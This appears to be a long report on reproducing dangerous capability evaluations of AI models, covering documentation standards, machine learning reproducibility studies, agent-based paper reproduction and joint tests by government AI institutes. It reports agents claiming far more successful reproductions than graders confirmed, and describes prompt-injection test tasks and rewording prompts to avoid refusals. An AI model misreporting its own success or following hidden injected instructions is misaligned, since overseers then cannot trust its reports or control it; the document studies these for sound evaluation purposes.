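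Unlike STREAM, Evaluation Cards specify exactly which benchmark, part and metric each score refers to. For example, GPT-5's reported 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a benchmark called MATH-500. A similar entry for the Virology Capabilities Test could have shown at once that 59% and 44% came from different versions. Such mix-ups may be common. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold set by Ghosh and colleagues. That threshold does not account for chance, and because most settings are missing, readers cannot tell whether a given gap is due to chance, a different set-up or an error.

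The Canadian government's guidance comes closer than STREAM to covering the grading details needed to rerun an evaluation. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the country's innovation and industry department (ISED), tells evaluators to make clear the formula or code behind a metric and the prompt and version of any model that does the grading. It also asks for the tested model's version, temperature and prompts, in enough detail for others to replicate the evaluation or relate it to their own use. The guidance aims for replication only "where feasible", and it lets evaluators share sensitive details only with trusted recipients.

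ISED wrote its guidance as part of a series by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The network's *Best Practice* (2026) also recommends a log of how the test was developed. Evaluators who refine their prompts or rubric over several rounds should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Rerunning the test requires only the final version, but the log is useful for judging whether the testers stopped improving their prompts when the results suited them. A team that got a different score could also use it to decide which changes to examine first. *Best Practice* does not cover agent tests and refers readers to other sources, including a draft from the US government, for advice on scaffolds and sandboxes.

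NIST AI 800-2 is a draft document on automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. CAISI released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote it mainly for the technical staff who do this work, and adoption is voluntary. CAISI says consistent practices for reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

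A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, July 2026), is less helpful. Its template for describing a model covers the architecture and parameters but not the filters that a developer puts around the model. This is a serious omission for a rerun, because the outsider has to match the developer's safeguards. Amironesei and Dunietz say they found no principled way to include some of the surrounding components without documenting the whole system, and they asked reviewers for suggestions. STREAM handles this better because it requires developers to list the safeguards that were active in each test.

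### A full-marks entry and what it leaves open

Suppose the hypothetical developer with the virology questions calls its model Heron 2 and publishes the entry below. The entry is meant to satisfy every applicable criterion in STREAM's first five groups. The sixth group applies to the developer's report as a whole.

> This test measures whether a model can give expert advice on failed virology experiments, the skill that the novices in our threat model (page 4) most clearly lack. It does not cover work with known weapons agents. Before testing, we decided that a score below 50%, our experts' average, would be evidence that Heron 2 lacks this skill, and that a higher score would lead to further tests. The test has 240 short-answer questions. We developed our prompts on a random 40 and report results for the other 200. One question of average difficulty is "Control wells that received no virus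 look as damaged as the infected ones. Give the likeliest cause and a way to check." The correct answer is "Bad medium; try it on fresh cells." Four virologists with doctorates wrote the rubric and two others checked it. We dropped questions on which they disagreed. Our older model Heron 1, unmodified, graded each answer right or wrong three times, and we used the majority grade. On 100 random answers it agreed well with three virologists (Cohen's kappa 0.78). We tested Heron 2-rc3, a late checkpoint with the public model's refusal training but no filters, which scores one point below the public model on a general science test. Two testers spent 30 hours comparing prompts, including rewordings to avoid refusals. The final prompt and the grader's instructions are in Appendix C. We used no tools, scaffold or fine-tuning, and set the temperature to 0.7 and the limit to 8,000 tokens (about 6,000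 words) per answer. Over five runs the mean score, which best reflects typical help, was 43% (95% confidence interval 37–49%). We counted refusals, 120 of 1,000 answers, as wrong. With web search added, the mean was 46% (40–52%). Ten virologists with doctorates, from three universities that answered our advertisement, averaged 50% (43–57%). Each answered 40 random questions and had six hours, with internet access but no AI. They took about eight minutes per question. We paid them by the hour, with a bonus for scores above 60%.

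Few real entries are this good. A reader can see what the score means and make a fair guess at how far to trust it. A team that wanted to rerun the test would still write back with questions:

- Does Heron 2-rc3 still exist, and can we use it without filters? A one-point difference on a science test doesn't tell us how close the public model is on virology.
- Which 200 questions did you use, and can we have them with the rubric?
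- Did the model receive anything besides the printed prompt, such as standing instructions or a setting for how long to reason?
- Does the 8,000-token limit include hidden reasoning, and how did you score answers that ran out of room?
- When a request to the model failed, did your software try again or record a wrong answer?
- Which version of Heron 1 did the grading, at what temperature, and can we use it?
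- Who decided what counted as a refusal? Some answers may name a cause and decline to give the check.
- What does the interval of 37–49% cover?

The answer to the last question would determine how the team interprets its own result. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with an interval from 74% to 89%, and explains that the interval is the range to expect from a different set of similar questions. If the developer calculated its interval in the same way, most of the width comes from the choice of questions. A rerun uses the same 200 questions, so its score should vary much less, perhaps between 41% and 45%. A rerun score of 48% would therefore suggest that something in the set-up had changed, even though it falls inside the printed interval.

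STREAM asks developers to mention non-obvious scoring details that could affect a replication, but the developer decides which details those are. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has skipped a requirement that applies only in some cases.

The developer could answer the questions about hidden instructions, token limits, failed requests, refusals and the interval in another half page, and none of that looks hazardous to publish. Outsiders could then imitate the method on their own questions, which would be an independent test. To run the original test, they would need the developer to give them the checkpoint, the test questions with their rubric, and the grading model. If they had these without the half page and got 48%, they would spend their first days guessing at settings.

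## What machine learning's reproducibility checklists and challenges showed

For years, machine learning researchers have had to guess at settings missing from one another's papers. Since about 2018 they have tried to reduce the guesswork with checklists, code policies and organised attempts at reproduction, and they have measured some of the results. These papers are easier to reproduce than dangerous capability evaluations because most describe methods that an outsider with enough computing power can run in full. A remedy that failed for them is therefore unlikely to work for a model that only its developer holds.

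### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes three measures that NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, introduced in 2019. Everyone who submitted a paper had to fill in a checklist, answering "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to items such as whether the paper defined its metrics. Under a new code policy, the organisers expected accepted papers that presented a new algorithm to come with code, but did not require it. They also ran a reproducibility challenge, in which anyone could pick an accepted paper and try to reproduce its results.

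The share of NeurIPS papers that came with code by the final deadline rose from less than half in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Without a comparison group, it is hard to say how much of the rise the policy caused. The organisers of ICML, another large conference, encouraged code in 2019 and said they would take it into account in their decisions, and 67% of papers there came with code. Either both policies worked or researchers were starting to share code anyway. Pineau and colleagues say they have no conclusive evidence of any effect on the quality of the papers.

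The checklist answers were less reliable than the code figures. About 87% of submissions claimed to define their measures clearly, yet 36% marked error bars "not applicable", although only 9% of submissions gave theory as their main subject. About 40% said they had included code from the start. No reviewer confirmed this for more than a quarter of those submissions, though some reviewers may not have looked. Even when reviewers knew they had the code, fewer than half opened it. A third of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

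People from 73 institutions signed up to reproduce 173 papers in the challenge, about 12% of the accepted papers. Many were students doing a course project. The organisers reviewed 84 of the resulting reports but published no overall success rate, because they found most reports too detailed and qualified to reduce to a score.

*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) examined the papers from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, using a language model to find and inspect their code. Of 5,290 papers at NeurIPS 2025, 5,066 seemed to link to code, but the team could download a repository for only 2,999 and found training or test code for 2,608, or 49% of all the papers. The language model had mistaken some links to other people's tools for the paper's own code, but more often the address did not work. This count isn't comparable with the 74.4% from 2019, which covers code that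 authors supplied or linked to by the deadline. A count of code that can be downloaded later is more relevant to someone planning a rerun.

Code sharing seems to have stalled at roughly half of all papers, after years in which every large conference encouraged it. Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked fall at all five conferences in 2025, but their own totals look milder. The share of accepted papers with shared code fell from 51% to 49% at NeurIPS and rose by almost a percentage point at ICML.

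### Working from the description alone

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tested how often an outsider could reproduce a paper from its written description. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to reproduce 255 papers by writing his own code, without looking at the original code even where it was public. He counted a paper as reproduced if he could confirm at least 75% of its claims, and he succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%).

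Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper, ten of which were related to whether he could reproduce it. The strongest was readability, which he measured by how often he had to read a paper before he had a nearly complete program. He reproduced every paper that took only one reading. This measure is partly circular, since an easy method needs fewer readings, but some of the more objective features also suggest that clearer papers are easier to reproduce. He was more likely to reproduce papers that stated their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, or gave more of their results in tables, and less likely to reproduce papers with many equations. He reproduced none of the papers that needed a computing cluster, although he had access to one.

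Raff had questions about 50 of the papers and wrote to the teams behind them. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied and one of the 24 whose authors did not. These 50 were probably his harder cases, because he reproduced 68% of the papers he never asked about. The replies may not have caused all of the difference between papers with and without a reply. Pineau and colleagues point out that researchers who know their results will hold up may be more willing to help, and that large replication studies in other disciplines found no similar benefit from involving the original team. Raff also did all the reproductions himself and chose papers that interested him.

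A year earlier, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) had been much more pessimistic in *State of the Art*. They checked 400 papers from two AI conferences for 16 items that a reproduction might need, such as the test data, the software versions and the experiment's code. None of the 325 papers that reported experiments had all 16, and the average paper had about a quarter. They concluded that most of the results were irreproducible, but they had not tried to reproduce any. They also scored wording strictly, crediting a paper with stating its research problem only if it explicitly called it one. Raff's 63.5% comes from a different sample, so it doesn't refute their conclusion, but it does suggest that a low documentation score is a poor predictor of whether a determined person can reproduce a paper.

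In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) set out to reproduce 30 highly cited studies. They set aside eight that needed data or hardware they could not get, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22 without contacting anyone. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven studies that had shared both code and data, and five of the 15 that had shared only data. The sample is small, and if sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about 6% of the time.

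The condition of the code hardly mattered. Researchers could still reproduce results from incomplete or badly documented code, presumably because even messy code contains details that an article leaves out. But all five attempts failed when the dataset online did not match the one in the article, as did both attempts where the original team had shared its program only in a compiled form that nobody could inspect.

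Raff found no significant link between releasing code and successful reproduction, but he never used the code. His result shows that researchers who release their code do not write noticeably better descriptions. It does not contradict the findings of Gundersen and colleagues, which show what happens when an outsider runs the code.

### Results that reproduce and are still wrong

A faulty experiment can give the same result every time it is rerun. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) studies one common fault of this kind, data leakage, in which a model learns from information it would not have in real use. Suppose researchers train a model to predict which patients will develop a disease, and the records include a drug that doctors prescribe only after diagnosing the disease. The model will score very well but be useless in a clinic. Anyone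 who reruns the code on the same records will get the same excellent score. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore define reproducibility more broadly than getting a paper's results again from its own code and data.

They and other researchers later drew up REFORMS, a checklist for scientists who use machine learning, with items on how they separated their training and test data. It has the same weakness as the NeurIPS checklist, because researchers who have not noticed a leak will answer in good faith that there is none.

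In a dangerous capability evaluation, the nearest equivalent is a model that saw the test questions during training. This usually makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is an error on the side of caution. But it can hide danger when a developer argues that its new model scores no higher than an older one it judged safe. If only the older model had seen the questions, its score is inflated and the new model passes the comparison too easily. Rerunning the evaluation on both models would reproduce both scores. An outsider would have to search the training data to find the problem, and that data is even harder to get than the model.

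Language models add another difficulty, because the program that presents the questions and scores the answers can itself change the result. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem. Even multiple-choice questions can be scored in several reasonable ways. One program prompts the model for a letter. Another calculates the probability the model assigns to the full text of each option and counts the most probable one as its answer.

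Even the second method has variants. Suppose the correct option has eight tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), each with a probability of 0.5, and a wrong option has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.3. A program that multiplies the probabilities gets 0.004 for the correct option and 0.027 for the wrong one, so it marks the model wrong. A program that corrects for length compares the probabilities per token, 0.5 and 0.3, and marks the model right. Both programs work as intended, and a model report could list either result as "accuracy". An outsider who sees only the model's outputs cannot use either variant and has to ask the model to answer with a letter, so the outsider's score may differ from the developer's purely because of the difference in access.

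### Agents that reproduce papers

Much of the work in these studies was installing software, finding missing files and fixing errors, and AI agents now do much of this work in other settings. If agents could do it reliably in reproduction studies, reruns would take much less human labor. Several groups have measured how close agents are to that reliability.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. In advance, they set one number to reproduce for each paper, how close the agent had to get, and how much computing it could use. They sorted the papers by what the original researchers had released. A separate language model graded each run from its logs and outputs, ignoring the agent's own verdict. The table lists their results alongside those of three other tests, but the scores measure different things and do not form a ranking.

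| Test | What the agents worked from | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, early 2025, as reported in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) | Machine learning papers without their code | Score of 21%; on a matched subset, 27% against 41% for humans |
| *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) | Social science papers without their code | Over 40% of the estimates produced matched exactly after rounding |
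| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper, code, data and trained model | 41% of papers |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper, code and data | 27% of papers |
| Salunkhe and colleagues | Paper and data | 15% of papers |
| Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPERBENCHX* | Published claims from 12 research areas | 14% of tasks in full; partial score of 59% |

Agents, like people, do best when they can run the original code. In successful RECLAIM runs, the agent had usually run the researchers' own program rather than writing a new one. Salunkhe and colleagues also note that recent models have nearly mastered CORE-Bench, an older test in which agents rerun released code that is known to work. Their own Run-tier papers were harder, although everything was available, because nobody had prepared the software environment.

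The agents often misjudged whether they had succeeded. They claimed 128 successes, but the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four models, claimed 19 when it had 27. Agents also tended to stop early, and failed attempts used on average 29% of the computing they were allowed. The most common mistake was to implement the method without checking any part of it against the numbers in the paper.

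Each run cost $12, or $66 per confirmed reproduction, which is very cheap compared with Raff's years of work or even a single 40-hour attempt. The low success rates may not hold for the best systems, since Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. But Wu and colleagues tested ten leading agent set-ups in October 2026, and on 71 of the 93 tasks none achieved a full reproduction. The agents often built and ran plausible models but failed at validating the results. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) likewise describes current agents as proficient engineers that struggle with the scientific side of replication.

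The largest effort so far combined people with agents. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face and AlphaXiv ran the *Reproducing ICML 2026* challenge, which invited participants to use coding agents to reproduce papers accepted at the conference. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days, about 13 times as many papers as the NeurIPS challenge attracted in 2019. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the ICML papers and a full reproduction of 266, or 12%. At least one claim was falsified or contested in 23%.

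These checks were often shallow. Hugging Face gave each of the first 750 applicants $20 in computing credit, enough for ten hours on one high-end processor at the rate Salunkhe and colleagues use. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. A cheap reproduction that fails is therefore weak evidence against a paper, because the agent may be at fault, and someone still has to check whether it was.

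An outsider reproducing a dangerous capability evaluation could have an AI agent do the days of work needed to set up the developer's test software, if the developer shares it. The agent should preferably use a model that the outsider can run on its own machines, because confidential questions about weapons should not pass through another company's servers. It would also be awkward to check a developer's result with an agent built on that developer's model.

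The grading part of RECLAIM looks more useful for now. The grading model traced each reported number to the run that produced it and, when the logs were unclear, recomputed the score from saved outputs. Human graders who scored the same runs without seeing the model's verdicts agreed with it fairly well on which runs had succeeded (an F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). Because this automated grading re-analyzes existing logs and outputs, it does not require access to the tested model.

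### Applying the lessons to closed models

The success rates from these studies exclude the papers most like a dangerous capability evaluation. Gundersen and colleagues set aside eight of their 30 articles, and Salunkhe and colleagues excluded 15 candidates that depended on a paid or closed service. Both teams would also have excluded an evaluation of an unreleased model. The 86% success rate with code and data doesn't predict how often outsiders could reproduce an evaluation whose developer publishes the code, because outsiders in those studies could run everything the code called for.

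A developer that published its prompts, agent software and scoring program would settle most of the questions that a model report leaves open, even without releasing the model. But outsiders could not reproduce the score from this code alone. The code for an ordinary machine learning paper usually builds the model being tested, while evaluation code only sends questions to it.

Raff could rebuild an algorithm from a paper because the paper was about the algorithm. A model report today does not contain nearly enough information to rebuild the model, and few outsiders could afford to try. In 2020, Pineau and colleagues could still answer worries about expensive experiments by pointing out that others had reproduced BERT, then a very large language model, within months of its release. Raff mentions people who were trying to rebuild GPT-2 after OpenAI withheld information about it on security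 grounds. Gundersen and colleagues warn that results on closed language models may be almost impossible to reproduce independently. Outsiders cannot reproduce results on unreleased models without the developer's help.

Contact with the original team matters more for dangerous capability evaluations than it did for Raff, who reproduced most papers without writing to anyone, because the developer has to supply the model as well as answer questions. A developer can therefore prevent an unwelcome rerun by replying slowly, and an outsider can't tell whether the delay is deliberate or the safety team is overworked. Raff's figures are a reason to take note when a developer doesn't reply, but they don't show that the developer's result is wrong.

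Ticked boxes are no more reliable in reports of dangerous capability evaluations than in conference papers, and they are probably less so. A conference reviewer could check whether a paper came with code by opening the file, but a reader of a model report can't check a developer's statement that it kept its transcripts or tested several prompts. The NeurIPS figures show how often such statements fail a simple check, even among researchers who had little to gain from a false one. Having an outside body check a few of a developer's statements, chosen at random, would be more useful than adding another page of criteria.

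The proposal by Hicsonmez and colleagues would suit closed models better than the code policies did. They accept that many researchers will never release their code, and ask instead for the logs of each main experiment and the model's saved outputs, with the program that scores them. A reviewer then runs the scoring program and compares the result with the paper. Five experienced reviewers tried this, and it took them about five minutes with a short script and up to an hour with a long one. Outputs from dangerous capability evaluations would be too sensitive for ordinary reviewers, but a developer could give them to UK AISI or CAISI. Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that someone could forge the files. The check would still catch honest mistakes in scoring and reporting, and a dishonest developer would have to invent a full set of consistent answers rather than a single percentage.

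When teams disagreed about an ICML paper, anyone could make another attempt, because the papers and many of their materials were public. Only testers the developer has admitted can retest an unreleased model. If there is just one such tester and its score differs from the developer's, no third party can rerun the test to see which of them made the mistake.

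## What happened when several institutes ran the same test

Several government institutes have run the same test on the same model and worked out together why their scores differed. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has run three joint exercises.

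| Exercise | Who ran the models | Who else took part | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | CAISI, UK AISI, Singapore | Other members, with advice | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions |
| Published February 2025 | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia; UK AISI for cyber | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea; the US on cyber analysis | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; two cyber benchmarks |
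| Published July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK AISI, EU AI Office and Australia for cyber | Canada, Japan, Kenya | Four unnamed models as agents, two as graders | Fraud and data leakage in nine languages; two cyber benchmarks |

### Three scores for one maths test

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the first exercise, a pilot on Llama, a model whose weights anyone can download. Experts from the three institutes met weekly and recorded the prompts and settings they chose. They knew two of their benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama.

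On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step before answering. CAISI and Singapore used the same eight examples, but CAISI's score was 96.4% and Singapore's was 89.9%.

The teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and to the parser, which picks the final answer out of the model's text. When a model reasons before answering, a tight limit can cut off the answer, and a parser that expects a different format can miss it. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. UK AISI's score was 94.8%, perhaps a little lower because UK AISI had used different examples.

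"Eight examples with step-by-step reasoning" accurately described all three set-ups, and a model report could easily say no more than that. An outsider working from such a report would have seen a shortfall of 6.5 points, with no logs to explain it. The institutes had planned the test together, used the same model and could ask each other questions, but they still had to debug their code together before their scores agreed.

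The gaps on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, came instead from differences in prompting, and none of the scores was a mistake. CAISI got an F1 score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and UK AISI 73.3. CAISI had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The other two had used basic instructions, to which Singapore added four examples and UK AISI none. Better elicitation apparently raised the score by more than nine points, even on an undemanding test. The teams found it more informative to report the spread of scores across prompting strategies than to choose one score as correct.

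### One team runs the test and the others grade it

The network avoided most of these differences in its second exercise by having one team run nearly everything. Singapore tested two models with harmful requests in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The other institutes graded the answers in the languages they knew. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese ones twice, judged the runs consistent enough, and used a single run for the results.

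Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments, to see whether the environment affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a short summary of the exercise, gives no figures for that comparison.

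For the cyber part, the members agreed the settings in advance, and UK AISI ran all the tests in its Inspect software. The network found that this saved time because nobody had to reconcile different prompts and logs. But it also made it harder to find errors like the one in Singapore's parser during the pilot, which came to light because two other teams got a higher score.

The main disagreements in this exercise were about grading. A language model graded every answer, and people then graded the same answers. The two grades differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. Most often, the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful help, and the grading model had passed the answer because of the warning. Vij and colleagues note that the human annotators also sometimes changed their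 minds when they saw the same prompt again.

### Changing one setting at a time

The July 2025 exercise tested agents. For the cyber part, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, Model E and Model F, on Cybench, which has 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks, and Intercode, which has 79 easier ones. The US did not take part, but the teams used CAISI's version of Cybench. The shared baseline was a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running Python code and Bash commands.

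Each institute then changed one setting and kept the rest fixed. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), doesn't list a separate baseline score for each institute, so it is better evidence of how much each setting matters than of whether three teams using the same protocol get the same score.

Temperature had the clearest effect. As the teams raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%. The model tried many more different commands but wasted more effort. Model F hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suspect that the difference came from two other settings, top-p and top-k, which stop a model from choosing very unlikely words. Model F had both restrictions and Model E had neither. The same temperature therefore allowed much more randomness in Model E than in Model F, and an outsider who knew only the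 temperature could not have reproduced either set-up.

The report also contradicts itself about which model was sensitive to temperature. Its detailed results show that it was Model E, but its list of key findings names Model F, as does the online summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The detailed results are more credible because two separate analyses in the report support them, so a team choosing a temperature from the summary alone would have been careful with the wrong model.

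Model E hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes, because Model E was mostly repeating itself. To estimate the effect of lower limits, the analysts took the finished runs and counted a success only if the model had used fewer tokens than the hypothetical limit. Both models had nearly all their successes before 1 million tokens.

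That finding probably doesn't apply to newer models. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of the institute's posts, lists later research that found large token budgets were needed to understand what recent models can do in cyber tests.

Changing the prompts and tools had small effects on success rates. Two reworded prompts lowered Model E's success rate on Intercode from 67.5% to about 62%, and one of them lowered Model F's from 56.5% to 50.8%. But when the teams analyzed all the runs statistically, they found no significant effect from prompts. When they took away the Python tool, the agents usually ran Python through Bash instead, and token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. With a tighter token limit, the models could have succeeded much less often without the tool.

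**Faults in the test environment** were harder to spot. In one Intercode task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another, the agent had to download a file that opened in a web browser but that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults did not cause all of these failures, because the agents could sometimes work around them. Even so, an outsider whose test machine had a working internet connection might get a higher score with the same model, tasks and prompts.

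Chance also affected results on individual tasks. About half of the Intercode tasks (49% for Model E and 57% for Model F) had both successes and failures in the ten attempts. If an outsider runs such a task once and gets a different outcome from the developer, the difference is almost no evidence of whether the developer reported its result correctly.

### Same transcripts, different grades

In the other part of the exercise, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked directly for help with fraud or with obtaining private data. Others were innocent, but either a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction or the agent could leak information by accident. An agent passed by refusing a malicious task, ignoring a hidden instruction or completing an innocent task safely.

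Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked its English grades, and the institutes compared the English results with those in their own languages. Because the agents produced only one set of English transcripts, differences between the institutes' English figures should come from the grading or the counting. Model A's English pass rate is 57.1% in Canada's chapter, 59.5% in South Korea's and 60% in France's. The lowest and highest figures differ by only four or five tasks.

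The gap was wider on smaller sets of tasks. For the 25 innocent English tasks, Australia reports that Model B passed 12%, or three tasks, and Japan reports 28%, or seven. According to Japan's chapter, its model letters may not match those in the rest of the report, but most of its other figures do. Australia attributes its low score mainly to tools that failed to run. Seah and colleagues say that some annotators forced every case into pass or fail while others more readily chose "not applicable", which might explain part of the difference.

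Automated grading caused much larger differences. Two language models graded the same transcripts. On average, one disagreed with people in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. The models were usually more lenient than people, but not always. In the 25 English leakage tasks with a hidden instruction, Japan's annotators passed one agent on 21 tasks, while a grading model passed it on 7. In the 25 innocent tasks, the annotators passed the other agent on 7, while the same grading model passed it on 18. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out, so two graders could give similar overall scores while disagreeing about many tasks.

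The grader's instructions were part of the problem. The first version listed only ways to fail, and the grading model marked some successful outcomes as failures. The team rewrote the instructions to define passes as well. France tried a different prompt that no longer asked the grader to identify the type of task, since the testers already knew it.

Translation introduced faults that the settings listed in a model report would not reveal. Some tools required names to match exactly, so in one Hindi task an agent that translated the names into English failed, while another that left them in Hindi succeeded. Elsewhere, translators had changed a name in the task but not in the corresponding tool.

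Broken tools could also make an agent look safer, as could a lack of ability. Model B's safety score on leakage tasks was eight points higher in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian team thought this was because the model was less able to carry out the hidden instructions in Farsi. In a dangerous capability evaluation, a broken tool makes the model look less capable than it is.

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) later studied one part of this work, agents leaking sensitive data in ordinary use, with no attacker involved.

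### What the network agreed on in 2026

In December 2025, CAISI hosted the network's members and industry representatives in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, says members agreed that evaluations should be transparent and "in principle, repeatable". Evaluators should report their methods, choices and reasons so that others can replicate the results and the analysis. They should also describe each evaluation separately, including its elicitation, and check it for faults, for example by reading transcripts. CAISI (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary".

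Members did not settle how flexible report templates should be, or what evaluators should keep secret when details of a method could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability. UK AISI notes that secrecy is less of a problem with public benchmarks. The network's exercises relied mostly on public benchmarks, so they gave members little experience of sharing secret tests.

Five months later, the network met in Seoul and finished *Best Practice*, its first guidance document. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance on comparing evaluations covers both how testers generate the outputs, including the model's settings, and how they score them. The maths pilot had gone wrong at both steps, with its token limit when generating outputs and its parser when scoring them. The document is for outside evaluators, so it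 does not commit developers to handing anything over.

In the same series, ISED suggests that the network's members are well suited to keeping test questions that should stay secret and to running evaluations with them. If two members held the same questions, one could repeat the other's test without making the questions public.

### Joint tests by the UK and the US

The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share research, staff and model access. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint evaluations of them in November and December 2024 respectively. In July 2026 they published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

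UK AISI lists all three evaluations as joint in its index but doesn't say how the institutes divided the work, so the label alone is not evidence of replication. Both institutes may have run the same tasks on the same model, in which case each repeated the other's work and they had a good chance of discovering a faulty parser. Or they may have divided the tasks between them, which would let them test more without repeating each other's work.

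One advantage of joint testing over a single outside tester is that both institutes have access to the model, so if their results differ, they can exchange logs and run the test again, as the teams did in the maths pilot. Any other institute with enough computing power could also test Kimi K3, because its weights are public.

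## Access to the model, from queries to weights

Institutes could test Llama and Kimi K3 without asking anyone, but the developers of most of the strongest models keep the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on their own servers. Outsiders then have only the access the developer allows, and this limits which reported results they can reproduce. With too little access, they can often still get a score, but for a different system from the one the developer tested.

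### Queries, with and without safeguards

Anyone with an account can use the public product to check results that the developer reports for the product itself, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests, and scores on harmless benchmarks that don't trigger its safeguards. The public product is poorly suited to checking dangerous capability scores. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards can hide what the model could otherwise do, and that limits on the number of requests can leave an outsider with too few answers for a firm result. At 50 questions a day, collecting the 1,000 answers for the hypothetical virology test would take 20 days, provided the company did not suspend the account first. The product may also give the model standing instructions that the outsider cannot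 see.

A developer can instead offer an interface with the safety filters off. These filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that check each request and answer and block the dangerous ones. Turning them off lets an outsider reproduce scores that the developer reports for the trained model alone. If they stay on, blocked answers look like failures, and in agent tests the error grows with the number of steps. If a filter stops 2% of an agent's steps and any block ends the attempt, the agent has a 55% chance of getting through a 30-step task without being blocked. A model that would otherwise succeed in 60% of its attempts would succeed in about 33%.

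Even without filters, a model will refuse requests it was trained to refuse. To reproduce a score that the developer got from a helpful-only model, an outsider therefore needs access to that model. Suppose a test has 300 tasks. The developer's helpful-only model solves 180, so the developer reports 60%. An outsider runs the version with refusal training, which refuses 100 tasks and solves 120 of the other 200, so the outsider reports 40%. If the threshold is 50%, the two teams would reach opposite conclusions about the same underlying capability, though neither made a mistake in running the test.

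The outsider could leave out the refusals and get 120 out of 200, or 60%, which matches the developer's score. But this works only if the model refuses easy and hard tasks equally often. If 80 of the 180 tasks it can solve were among the 100 it refused, it would solve only 100 of the other 200, and the score without refusals would be 50%. If only 40 were, the score would be 70%. An outsider without the helpful-only model can't tell which case applies, and can report only a range, from 40% (the 120 tasks the model solved) to 73% (those plus the 100 it refused).

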